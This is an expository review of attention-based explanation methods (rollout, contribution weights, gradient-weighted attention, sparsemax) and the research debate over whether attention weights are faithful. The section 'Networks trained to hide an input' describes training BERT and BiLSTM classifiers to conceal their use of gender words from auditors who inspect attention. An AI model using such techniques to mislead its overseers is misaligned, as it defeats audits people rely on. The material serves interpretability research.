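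### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout, a method for tracing the weights back through the layers. It averages the weights across heads in each layer to get a table W, mixes in the identity matrix I to represent the residual connection (A = 0.5W + 0.5I), and multiplies the resulting tables together from the last layer back to the first.

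Suppose a model has two layers and reads two words, "film" and "superb". In the last layer, "film" gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to "superb". In the layer below, "film" gives 0.2 to itself and 0.8 to "superb", while "superb" gives 0.4 to "film" and 0.6 to itself. After averaging each layer's weights with the identity matrix, the shares for "film" in the last layer are 0.95 for itself and 0.05 for "superb". In the lower layer, "film" gives 0.6 to itself and 0.4 to "superb", and "superb" gives 0.2 to "film" and 0.8 to itself. For "film", rollout gives "superb" a share of 0.95 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.42, compared with 0.1 from the last layer's original weights alone.

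Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb is singular or plural. They compared several rankings of the words with a leave-one-out ranking. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. But raw attention in the first layer reached 0.69, probably because the vectors there still belong to single words. On a sentiment model, they compared the rankings with gradients instead, and both raw attention and rollout correlated at only about 0.1.

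Rollout doesn't use the values, so it has the same problems as a single weight. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that it can give high relevance to inputs whose positive and negative contributions should have cancelled. Repeated averaging may also blur the result. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, found that in transformers trained to predict age from metabolic measurements, the rows of the rollout table grew more alike with depth, until every position had nearly the same profile of sources. They caution that this convergence alone isn't evidence that a network has learned anything. They use rollout to diagnose how attention spreads, not as a faithful attribution.

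### Adding the size and direction of the values

The norm-based analysis in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) includes the values as well as the attention weights. Within a head, each position j adds the vector aⱼf(xⱼ) to the output, where aⱼ is the attention weight and f applies the value matrix and then the head's output matrix. The analysis measures the length of this vector, ‖aⱼf(xⱼ)‖.

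BERT gives large weights to the marker that separates passages of text, even though the marker has no meaning of its own. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the marker's vectors are small where its weights are large, with a rank correlation of −0.69, so it adds little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06.

A length has no sign either. Cunningham and Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, therefore measure how far each vector points in the direction of the layer's output o:

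contribution weight = (o · aⱼf(xⱼ)) / ‖o‖²

These numbers add up to 1 across all heads and positions, and a vector that points against the output gets a negative number. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta, the first token (a word, part of a word or a marker) gets 0.708 of the attention on average but contributes only 0.142. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five open-weight models, where the first token's value vector is typically 3 to 10 times shorter than usual.

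The first token still has a function. When Cunningham and Cirone shrank its value vector towards zero, LLaMA's predictions got steadily worse. They think the vector cancels out noise from many small weights on other tokens, since it points slightly against those tokens' value vectors.

They also removed tokens in order of importance from four language models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Contribution weights gave better comprehensiveness and sufficiency than attention weights or norms, although the main tests did not remove tokens like the first one. These results support using the values as well as the weights. But a contribution weight describes one layer's output at one position, and a positive weight may still count against the network's final answer.

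### Weighting attention by gradients

Chefer and colleagues connect attention to the final answer by taking the gradient of one chosen class's score with respect to each attention weight, instead of each input. In the film review, these gradients are 0.1, 2.0 and −1.0, the same as the pushes in the table. Multiplying them by the attention weights gives 0.07, 0.40 and −0.10, which match the contributions exactly. With many layers, the match is no longer exact.

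Their original method multiplies the gradients by relevance scores, which it passes backwards through the whole network. *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (Chefer, Gur and Wolf, 2021) uses the attention weights instead of these scores. For each layer, the method multiplies every weight by its gradient, replaces negative results with zero and averages over the heads to get a table Ā. It starts with R as the identity matrix and updates it layer by layer with R ← R + ĀR. A drawback of replacing negatives with zero is that "slow" would get a score of 0, as if it had no effect.

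In the 2020 paper, Chefer and colleagues ran a deletion test on ImageNet photographs, plotting accuracy instead of probability. Their original method had an area under the curve of 17.0, against 20.1 for rollout and 24.0 for raw attention. Some of this lead may come from telling the method which class to explain, an advantage Grad-CAM also had in the MRI study. Gradient-weighted attention also did well on hospital records. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) compared it with integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline input, and found it about as faithful and roughly 15 times faster.

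### Which of these are built-in

Attention weights are part of the computation that produces the network's output, as Gao and colleagues require of a built-in explanation. RETAIN's contributions are too, because they are the terms the model adds up to produce its score. The vectors in norm-based analysis are also part of the computation, but researchers calculate their lengths and contribution weights afterwards, and the network never uses them.

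Rollout and gradient-weighted attention are post-hoc methods that use attention weights. Rollout multiplies a transformer's attention tables together, which no transformer does to make a prediction, and Abnar and Zuidema themselves call it post hoc. Jia and colleagues describe rollout as closer to the network's forward computation than gradient-based methods are, which is fair, since rollout needs only weights that the network has already computed.

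A method labelled "attention-based" can still be post-hoc. *There is More to Attention* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2025) applies the label to rollout and to a method that scales attention by gradients, but classes Chefer and colleagues' original method as "attribution-based". These categories describe what a method is made from, and all three methods are post-hoc.

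## Whether attention weights identify the inputs that mattered

People who print attention weights over a text and read the heaviest words as the reasons for a prediction rely on three premises:

1. The vector at a word's position stands for that word.
2. A word with a larger weight has a larger effect on the output.
3. Different weights would have produced a different output.

The arithmetic of a single layer already gives reason for doubt, but only experiments can show how far trained networks depart from these premises. Jain and Wallace (2019) ran the best-known experiments in *Attention is not Explanation*, using ten datasets that included film reviews, news articles, hospital discharge summaries and question-answering tasks. Their main network was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads a text in both directions, so each vector that its attention layer averages can contain information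 from every word. For comparison, they also trained networks with an averaging encoder, which processes each word separately before the attention layer.

### Whether a position stands for its word

Jain and Wallace ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders. A τ of 0.4 means that 70% of pairs are in the same order. Across datasets and predicted classes, the mean τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 with the BiLSTM and from 0.48 to 0.84 with the averaging encoder. On one of the question-answering tasks, it was 0.17 with the BiLSTM and 0.84 with the averaging encoder.

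The two kinds of network used the same texts and the same attention formula, but attention weights disagreed with the gradients mainly where the encoder had mixed information between words. This suggests that much of the disagreement comes from what the attended vectors contain, because if attention weights were a poor guide to importance in general, they should have disagreed with the gradients in both kinds of network.

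Part of this agreement, however, comes from how the gradients were computed. Jain and Wallace held the attention weights fixed, so with an averaging encoder, the gradient for a word is its attention weight multiplied by the effect of its own vector. They were therefore comparing attention with a number that has attention as a factor. Leave-one-out doesn't have this problem, and it also agreed with attention better in the averaging networks than in the BiLSTMs, by about 0.375 on average.

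Jain and Wallace also considered whether long texts lower τ artificially, since most words hardly matter and are ranked almost at random. That noise should reduce agreement between any two rankings, yet gradients and leave-one-out agreed with each other better than either did with the BiLSTM's attention, by 0.2 or more on average. Jain and Wallace do not, however, treat gradients as ground truth.

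### Whether larger weights have larger effects

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) used an easier test. They examined only whether attention correctly ranks the vectors it averages, not whether each vector represents its word. In a trained network, they set some attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the predicted class changed.

For example, in the review "Slow, superb film", "film" had the largest attention weight, and the contributions added up to 0.37. If any total above zero counts as positive, removing "film" leaves the prediction positive, because the total rises to 1.00. The prediction turns negative only once "superb" is removed too. Removing "superb" first would have lowered the total to −0.04 and flipped the prediction at once, so the attention ranking needs two removals where one is enough. Ranking by the gradient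 of the score with respect to each attention weight puts "superb" first and needs only one.

Serrano and Smith ran the test on product, film and business reviews and on questions sorted by topic, with five or ten classes. The final attention layer averaged sentences in some of their networks and words in others. Removing the most attended sentence usually changed the output more than removing a random one, which is some evidence that attention identifies the inputs that matter. But it changed the decision in only 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. Redundancy probably explains some of this, since several sentences may each be enough to show that a question is about sport.

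They then removed items one by one until the decision flipped, following either the attention ranking or the gradient ranking. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, the gradient ranking needed fewer removals in at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. The type of encoder again made a large difference. With a recurrent encoder and attention over hundreds of words, the decision often stayed the same after a large share of the words had been removed, even though only a few had high weights. Decisions flipped much sooner when the encoder combined each word with only the two nearest words on each side. They flipped sooner still in networks with no encoder, where the attention ranking did about as well as the gradient ranking or better.

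Later work found more support for using attention to rank vectors. Wen, Subbalakshmi and Yang (2022), in *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective*, estimated how much information each vector contains about the network's output. They pooled the most attended vectors from all the test texts, then the second most attended, and so on, and compared the order of attention with the order of information. Agreement between the two, measured by a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to high ranks, averaged 0.80 for additive attention, the formula behind the main results of both 2019 studies, but only 0.45 for the dot-product formula that transformers use. The attention order became unreliable when the weights were close together. Because Wen and colleagues pooled across texts, a high τ shows that heavily weighted vectors tend to be informative,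 but not that the heaviest one mattered most in a given text. They add that their analysis doesn't connect the vectors to the original words.

As *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out, most of this debate concerned encoders that classify text. The mismatch between a token's attention weight and its effect is more visible in current language models. LLaMA's first token, for example, has a large weight but contributes little. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls such a token an attention sink. In the models that *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) examines, the last token of a prompt gives 64% to 80% of its attention to the first token and itself.

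Even a sink's role varies between models. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports that in most of the tested families of models that take both pictures and text, sinks received 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the layer's output. Discarding the sinks changed none of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers. Gemma-4 has the same attention pattern, but its sinks have value vectors of ordinary size and the model depends on them. Two models can therefore have nearly identical heat maps when only one depends on its sinks, and the attention weights alone don't show which one.

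### Whether other weights would change the output

Jain and Wallace tested the remaining premise by changing the attention weights in trained networks while keeping the vectors fixed. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one example, a network predicted a 0.01 probability that a film review was positive, with heavy attention on the word "waste". Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of only 0.006.

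They also searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. In the film review, the emphasis moved from "waste" to "was" and the probability stayed at 0.01. But changing the weights did change the output for patients whom the network classified as diabetic, probably because a few words in such records are decisive.

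One reason such weights are easy to find is that a recurrent encoder tends to produce similar vectors at every position, as *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) explains, and an average of similar vectors hardly depends on the weights. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) proposes penalising this similarity during training. The resulting networks were about as accurate as ordinary ones. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) reports that removing the vectors they attended to most changed their decisions more easily than in ordinary networks.

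The other reason is that a binary classifier reduces many weights to one number. "Slow, superb film" would still score 0.37 with weights of 0.543 on "slow", 0.457 on "superb" and zero on "film", even though its three vectors are quite different and each represents only one word. If three weights must add up to 1 and produce a given score, one of them can still vary freely. In a review of 179 words, the average length in one of the film-review datasets, 177 of the weights can. A search for other weights that give the same score will therefore often succeed, whether or not the original weights were a good explanation.

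Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied to Jain and Wallace in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They found the correlation results convincing, but they rejected the argument that attention cannot explain a prediction if different weights would give much the same one. In their view, attention provides *an* explanation, which need not be the only one. They also objected to how Jain and Wallace found the alternative weights. A network computes its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace instead solved for new weights separately for each text, without using that component or showing that any network would produce them.

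Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and ran them on BiLSTMs for binary classification. In the simplest, they replaced the learned attention weights with equal ones. F1, a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false alarms, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes records and from 0.938 to 0.899 on the anaemia records. On two sets of news texts it fell by less than 0.01. They dropped both sets because the network did not need attention to classify these texts. Jain and Wallace's lowest correlation, 0.08, came from one of the dropped sets. Without that set, their lowest would have been 0.17.

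They also retrained the networks from different random starting points to see how much attention varies by chance. It barely varied on single sentences from film reviews but varied a lot on records of patients without diabetes, so very different adversarial weights for those records are less surprising.

The other two tests belong together. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversaries, whole networks with a loss that rewarded them for matching the original's outputs while moving their attention away from the original's. Some of these had almost the same F1 and outputs as the original, with an average divergence in attention of 0.41 to 0.51. Then they trained a simple network that processes one word at a time and made it average the words with weights taken from elsewhere. If the weights marked useful words, they should help it:

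| Dataset | F1 with equal weights | F1 with the BiLSTM's weights | F1 with an adversary's weights | F1 of the adversary itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.404 | 0.753 | 0.503 | 0.690 |
| Anaemia | 0.873 | 0.931 | 0.932 | 0.938 |
| Film-review sentences | 0.812 | 0.824 | 0.592 | 0.815 |
| Full film reviews | 0.863 | 0.905 | 0.700 | 0.905 |

The simple network performed better with the BiLSTM's attention weights than with weights it learned itself, so the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary and tend to mark words that predict the label. But like ROAR, this test measures a second network's performance, so it can't show which words the BiLSTM relied on.

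The adversary's results support both sides. On full film reviews it was as accurate as the original network, but its weights were a worse guide than equal weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that its attention is not as good an explanation as the original's. The result also shows that a network can classify well while its attention favors less useful words, which was Jain and Wallace's worry. Wen and colleagues later found that the heaviest weights in such adversaries still fall on informative vectors. This would be expected if the encoder spreads information across the text, because a vector can then be informative even when the word at its position is not.

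### Networks trained to hide an input

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether someone could use this freedom to mislead an auditor. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training loss:

penalty = −λ × log(1 − total attention on forbidden words)

The logarithmic part is zero when the forbidden words get no attention, about 0.7 when they get half and 4.6 when they get 99%. λ sets how much the penalty counts. The formula doesn't penalize the network for using the words, only for giving them attention.

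Pruthi and colleagues trained networks to predict from short biographies whether a person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They removed most of the female surgeons and male physicians from the data to encourage the networks to rely on gender. An ordinary BiLSTM gave 50.3% of its attention to words such as "she" and "Mr", and was right 96.4% of the time. Training with a penalty on attention to these words reduced their share to 0.08% but left accuracy unchanged. Networks trained without any gender words reached only 93.3% accuracy, so the penalised network must still have used those words.

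BERT gave similar results even when the penalty applied to the largest share of attention that any head gave to gender words. That share fell from 99.7% to less than 0.001%, while accuracy went from 97.2% to 97.1%. But when the penalty covered an entire film review and left out only the irrelevant sentence after it, the BiLSTM's accuracy dropped from 76.9% to about 61%, though BERT's stayed near 91%.

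They also tested how the networks did this, using a task in which pronouns determined the answer. After training, they set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero. The BiLSTM was still right more than 99% of the time, because its encoder had copied the information to other positions. This is the most direct evidence in the debate that the vector at a position need not represent the word there. The accuracy of a network with no encoder fell to about 50%, the level of guessing. It had kept using the pronouns through their tiny weights, and had made their vectors much larger to compensate. Attention weights can therefore be manipulated to mislead an auditor even when no encoder mixes the words, unless the auditor also checks the size of the vectors.

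Three graduate students then judged predictions from the occupation networks, with words highlighted according to attention. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when the highlights showed ordinary attention, and none when they showed the manipulated attention. They also rated how well the highlights captured what drove the predictions, giving the manipulated ones 2.67 out of 4 and the ordinary ones 3.00. Three people is a small group, but they agreed almost perfectly with one another.

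Pruthi and colleagues do not show that ordinary training hides inputs in this way. Their result matters most when a network's builder has something to gain from the explanation. A lender could train a credit model with such a penalty and then offer its attention weights as evidence that the model ignores an applicant's sex.

Even faithful highlights might not help people. Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, assigned 180 people with no background in the field to nine groups and showed them an image classifier's predictions on photographs of birds. Eight groups also saw explanations, each from a different method. The participants then judged which images the classifier would get right. The five groups that saw heat maps did no better than the group that saw no explanation. Explanations based on concepts, or on changes to the image that would have led to a different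 answer, helped.

The title of Akula and Zhu's paper goes beyond what their experiment tested. They use "attention" for any heat map over an image, and they made the maps by applying post-hoc methods such as Grad-CAM and LIME to a network without attention layers. They also assumed that the maps were faithful. The study is evidence that highlighting regions of an image may not help people predict a classifier's mistakes, but it provides no evidence about whether attention weights match the inputs a network used.

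### Tests on hospital data in 2026

Most of this evidence comes from older networks. Two studies from 2026 revisit the question using hospital data, where one attended position often corresponds to a visit or a lab test.

*A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*, the March study that found gradient-weighted attention both faithful and fast, compared six explanation methods on three tasks: predicting death, length of stay and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. It combined comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap into a single score. Across six pairings of task and attention-based network, gradient-weighted attention beat integrated gradients in four, each of the other methods in at least five, and a random ranking in all six. It did poorly on a transformer that predicted length of stay with only 24% accuracy, compared with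 about 58% for the other networks.

The methods differ greatly in running time. For all 137,778 patients in the mortality task, the study's estimates are 64 hours for LIME and 300 hours for SHAP, which averages the effect of each input over many combinations of the others. Both were less faithful than gradient-weighted attention in five of the six pairings.

To test whether attention reduces accuracy, the researchers added an attention layer to StageNet, a recurrent network for patient records. They conclude that it does no harm, which is about right for two of the tasks. F1 for predicting death went from 0.619 to 0.610, and accuracy on length of stay from 58.6% to 58.2%. For ketoacidosis, though, F1 fell from 0.168 to 0.057. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on the cut-off for a positive prediction, stayed at 0.08, so the fall may come mostly from the cut-off,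 but a hospital that used the network unchanged would still notice the difference.

The study did not test raw attention weights. Its result supports attention as an ingredient of an explanation, combined with gradients.

In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) tested the attention weights themselves. Their network predicts a patient's next measurements. For each variable, such as heart rate or lactate, it stores the latest value, the time since that measurement and the recent slope. Two attention layers average across variables, one using the latest values and the other the slopes. Each vector they average comes from a single variable, so each position corresponds to one input variable.

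Joshi and Hauskrecht set the three largest weights in each layer to zero and rescaled the others, as Serrano and Smith had done. On a dataset with 37 variables, this raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, to roughly nineteen times its baseline of about 0.0023. Removing the three smallest weights changed the error by about 0.00001. Unlike Pruthi and colleagues' manipulated network, this one was evidently not using its least attended variables through oversized vectors.

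They conclude that the weights are faithful, but their test is lenient. It compares the inputs ranked highest by attention with those ranked lowest, but doesn't compare attention's ranking with one from another method. In Serrano and Smith's experiments, heavily weighted items also mattered more than others, even where ranking by gradients found the decisive items sooner. Rescaling the remaining weights may also exaggerate the effect of removing inputs. In one example, where the network predicts creatinine, the three largest weights add up to 0.91. Removing them means multiplying the remaining weights by about eleven, which produces an average that the later layers may never have received in training.

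The network's equations also limit what its attention weights can explain. The weights depend on which variables are involved, whether the patient has had each test and how long ago, but not on the results. Two patients given the same tests at the same times get the same weights, even if one has normal results and the other is critically ill. The network also adds the latest value of the target variable directly to its prediction, outside the attention layers. In a case with dangerously high lactate, it predicted 21.33, the sum of the last measurement (16.96) and two corrections (4.13 and 0.24). Attention contributed only to the corrections. Joshi and Hauskrecht explain why the most attended variables, led by bicarbonate, make clinical sense, but the weights would have been the same if the patient's bicarbonate had been normal.

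### What each side would now accept

The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace limited their conclusion mostly to recurrent encoders and acknowledged that a network might be unlikely to produce the adversarial weights they found. Serrano and Smith wrote that attention "noisily predicts" importance. Sceptics can therefore accept that heavily weighted positions usually matter more than random ones, and that the weights are more trustworthy when each attended vector contains a single input.

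Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that networks with very different attention can give nearly the same outputs, and warned researchers against looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation". Defenders of attention can accept that the weights need testing in each network and that a plausible heat map doesn't count as a test. Some researchers now run such tests. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention as one explanation, not the only one, and checks how predictions change when the most attended sentences are removed. *CAMAL* (2026) trains an image network to place its attention on outlined regions. Removing the most attended pixels lowers this network's confidence faster than it does in a network with ordinary attention.

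Researchers still disagree about whether raw weights are worth using when better rankings are available. *The elephant in the interpretability room* asks in its subtitle why anyone would use attention as an explanation "when we have saliency methods". The best answer is that the weights come with every prediction and take no extra computation, but the March study weakens this answer by showing that adding gradients is practical even for large numbers of patients. Raw weights remain useful for a quick look at where a network gathers information. They can't show that a network ignored a forbidden input, because Pruthi and colleagues' networks gave such inputs almost no weight and used them anyway.

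## Sparse attention

Softmax gives every word some weight, so an attention map over a 300-word text has 300 entries, most of them a fraction of a percent. Someone has to choose a cut-off below which words don't count, which is risky because some of Pruthi and colleagues' networks used forbidden words through tiny weights. Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that can return weights of exactly zero, so the network's own computation determines which words have non-zero weights and nobody has to choose a cut-off.

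Softmax can't produce a zero because exp(s) is positive for every finite score s. A word that scores 20 points below the top word still gets about two billionths of the top word's weight.

### Sparsemax

Attention weights must not be negative and must add up to 1. The set of all lists of numbers that meet these two conditions is called the probability simplex. For three words it is a triangle whose corners are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). A point on one of its sides has at least one zero. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, proposed taking the point of the simplex that lies nearest to the scores:

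sparsemax(s) = the weights p that minimise (p₁ − s₁)² + (p₂ − s₂)² + (p₃ − s₃)²

The scores usually lie outside the triangle, so the nearest point is often on a side or a corner.

There is a short way to find it. Suppose two words have positive weights, and the first weight is further below its score than the second. Moving a little weight from the second word to the first would then bring the weights closer to the scores. At the nearest point no such move can help, so every positive weight must differ from its score by the same amount, τ. A word whose score is below τ would need a negative weight, and gets zero instead:

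pⱼ = max(0, sⱼ − τ), with τ chosen so that the weights add up to 1

Suppose three words have scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.1. If all three kept some weight, τ would be (1.9 − 1) / 3 = 0.3, and the third weight would be −0.2, which isn't allowed. If only the top two keep weight, τ is (1.8 − 1) / 2 = 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax gives 0.45, 0.37 and 0.18 for the same scores.

The third score could be anything below 0.4 without changing the result, and deleting the third word wouldn't change it either. With softmax, deleting any word raises the weights of the others, as deleting "film" did in the three-word review. With sparsemax, a vector with zero weight contributes nothing and has no leave-one-out effect. Zero weights also block one of the two tricks in Pruthi and colleagues' networks, because an oversized vector multiplied by zero is still zero, but not the other, in which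 the encoder copies a word's information to a different position.

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax on SNLI, a collection of 570,000 sentence pairs. The network has to judge whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 82.2% of test pairs with sparsemax, 82.1% with softmax and 81.0% without attention, so setting some weights to zero did not reduce accuracy. In a sentence about a boy riding a camel through a crowd, only "rides", "on" and "camel" had weights above zero when the network judged whether the boy was riding an animal. The paper supports its claim that sparse attention is more interpretable with four examples of this kind. In each of them, the weights applied to vectors from a recurrent network that had already mixed information from different words.

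### Adjustable versions

Sparsemax has no setting for how many zeros it produces. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) introduced a family of functions called entmax that has one, α. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (2026) writes it in this form:

pⱼ = max(0, (α − 1)sⱼ − τ)^(1/(α − 1))

Again, τ makes the weights add up to 1. The formula is sparsemax at α = 2 and approaches softmax as α falls towards 1. Any α above 1 allows weights of exactly zero, and a common choice is α = 1.5.

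Sparsegen, from Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues (2018), in *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax*, has a setting λ, which must be below 1. In its simplest form, sparsegen divides every score by 1 − λ and then applies sparsemax. A λ close to 1 spreads the scores far apart, so few words stay above the threshold, while a very negative λ squeezes them together and every word keeps some weight. For the same three scores:

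| Function | Score 1.0 | Score 0.8 | Score 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.18 |
| Entmax, α = 1.5 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| Sparsemax | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Sparsegen, λ = 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

A function that can return zeros doesn't always do so, as the entmax row shows. With α = 1.5, the third word's weight would reach zero only if its score fell to about −0.51.

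### Zeros that save time

Many methods called "sparse attention" are meant to save computation, not to explain a model's output. In a transformer every word attends to every other, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length, and these methods skip some of the comparisons. Windowed attention lets each word attend only to its neighbours, perhaps the nearest 500. A word outside the window gets a weight of zero whatever it is, so the zero is no evidence that the word was irrelevant. Top-k attention keeps the k highest scores for each query. Its zeros do depend on the text, but it always keeps k words, however many of them matter.

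Entmax can serve both purposes. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) uses it inside transformer attention, and *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) uses it to help models handle long texts. *EntmaxKV* (2026) uses it for speed, by skipping words. Under entmax, this leaves the answer unchanged as long as every skipped word has zero weight, whereas softmax gives every word some weight, so skipping any of them changes the answer slightly.

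### Sparse weights over mixed vectors

An exact zero removes a vector from the average, but the vector may not represent the word at its position. Suppose the vector at position 1 is 30% word 1 and 70% word 2, and sparsemax gives position 1 a weight of 1 and position 2 a weight of 0. The attention map is as sparse as possible and highlights only word 1, but the output depends mostly on word 2.

Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021), in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, tested whether this happens in trained networks. They used three of Jain and Wallace's two-class datasets: full film reviews (IMDb), single sentences from film reviews (SST) and news posts on two topics (20 Newsgroups). They trained BiLSTMs and small transformers (two layers, one head) on each dataset, with either softmax or sparse attention.

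They first measured how mixed the vectors were. For each vector, they used gradients to find every input word's share of influence on it, then computed the entropy of those shares, scaled from 0 (one word has all the influence) to 1 (all words have equal influence). In the softmax BiLSTM, the average was 0.71 on IMDb and 0.93 on SST. For a review of average length (179 words), 0.71 is the entropy if about 40 words share the influence equally. Sparsemax lowered the entropy in five of the six pairings of network and dataset, mostly by very little. The paper suggests that sparse attention may encourage more mixing, but these figures, if anything, suggest less mixing.

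Next they compared the attention weights with gradient-based importance, once for the internal vectors and once for the input words:

| Network and dataset | Vectors, softmax | Vectors, sparsemax | Inputs, softmax | Inputs, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDb | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
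| Transformer, IMDb | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

These are average rank correlations (Kendall's τ). In the BiLSTM on IMDb, sparsemax made attention an almost perfect guide to the important vectors but a slightly worse guide to the important words than softmax did. The gap between the two correlations is the paper's best evidence, and it appears in every row. The fall in the correlation with inputs is less consistent, and for the BiLSTM on SST it rose from 0.25 to 0.45. Across these comparisons and a second set that used leave-one-out instead of gradients, the correlation with inputs fell in seven cases and rose in five. The leave-one-out results also cast doubt on whether sparse attention finds the important vectors. In the transformers with sparsemax, the correlation between attention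 over the vectors and leave-one-out importance was only 0.15 to 0.25, though this was still higher than with softmax.

Some of the change from softmax to sparsemax comes from the zeros themselves. In the BiLSTM, a vector with zero weight has a gradient of exactly zero, so attention and importance automatically agree on it. In a similar network that Treviso and Martins trained, the average review had 280 words, 13 of them with non-zero weights. For such a review, attention orders 3,549 of the 39,060 pairs of words, and the rest are ties between zeros. All but 78 of the ordered pairs compare a zero with a non-zero weight. So even if the order among the 13 were random, the correlation between attention and importance would average 0.98, the same as in the table.

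The effect on the comparison with inputs is the opposite. Every input word has some importance, so ranking the words by importance produces almost no ties, and the version of Kendall's τ that Meister and colleagues used lowers the correlation when attention weights are tied. With 13 non-zero weights out of 280, the highest possible correlation is √(3,549 / 39,060), or 0.30. With 13 out of 179 it is 0.37, and with 3 out of 19, which is typical of an SST sentence, it is 0.55. Softmax has no such limit, so ties alone could explain the BiLSTM's fall on IMDb from 0.36 to 0.31, and the rise on SST is more impressive because it happened despite the ties. When Meister and colleagues increased λ in sparsegen, the correlation with inputs on IMDb drifted down, as it would if the highest possible correlation were falling.

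They also tested whether sparse attention goes with a small set of important inputs by correlating λ with the entropy of the inputs' importance for the output. The correlations were all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94, which they took to mean that importance spreads out as attention gets sparser. But as they correctly state elsewhere, a larger λ gives sparser attention, so importance became more concentrated unless the printed signs are wrong. Laha and colleagues themselves state the direction of λ backwards in one sentence, though their formula shows that a larger λ gives sparser attention. The entropy was still high at every setting, so sparse attention did not leave the output depending on a handful of words.

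Meister and colleagues also repeated the earlier experiments with adversarial attention. Moving the attention in a trained BiLSTM reduced its accuracy on IMDb from 90% to 76%, but a network trained from scratch to attend elsewhere still reached 90%. They infer that training had moved the information to other positions, as it had in Pruthi and colleagues' networks.

The study gives good reason to reject the inference that few non-zero weights mean few influential inputs. It gives much weaker evidence that sparse attention is a worse explanation than softmax attention.

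### A test with words in a bag

Treviso and Martins (2020), in *The Explanation Game*, reached a more favourable result with similar networks. They treat an explanation as a message. A classifier labels a text, and an explainer passes a few of the text's words to a "layperson", usually a simple linear model, which guesses the classifier's label without knowing the order of the words. The score is the share of texts on which the guess matches the classifier's label, whether or not that label is correct.

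Given ten words per IMDb review, the layperson matched the classifier on 67.3% of reviews when the words were random, 86.3% when they were selected by gradients and 93.1% when they were selected by softmax attention. For a classifier with sparsemax, the ten most attended words gave 93.3%. Sending every word with a non-zero weight, about 13 on average, gave 93.2% without the number being set in advance. Sparsemax also scored higher than softmax on SST, Yelp reviews and SNLI, by 1.1 to 4.2 percentage points, but 1.7 points lower on news articles. Treviso and Martins caution that scores are comparable only between explanations of the same classifier, and the softmax and sparsemax scores come from different ones. Attention and gradients can be compared within the softmax network, where attention scored higher.

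Sparsemax's zeros did not help people in the same way. Two annotators saw word clouds from 200 IMDb reviews and guessed each review's sentiment. Their guesses matched the classifier's on 89.3% of reviews with softmax's top five words, 89.0% with sparsemax's top five, and 87.8% with all of sparsemax's non-zero words.

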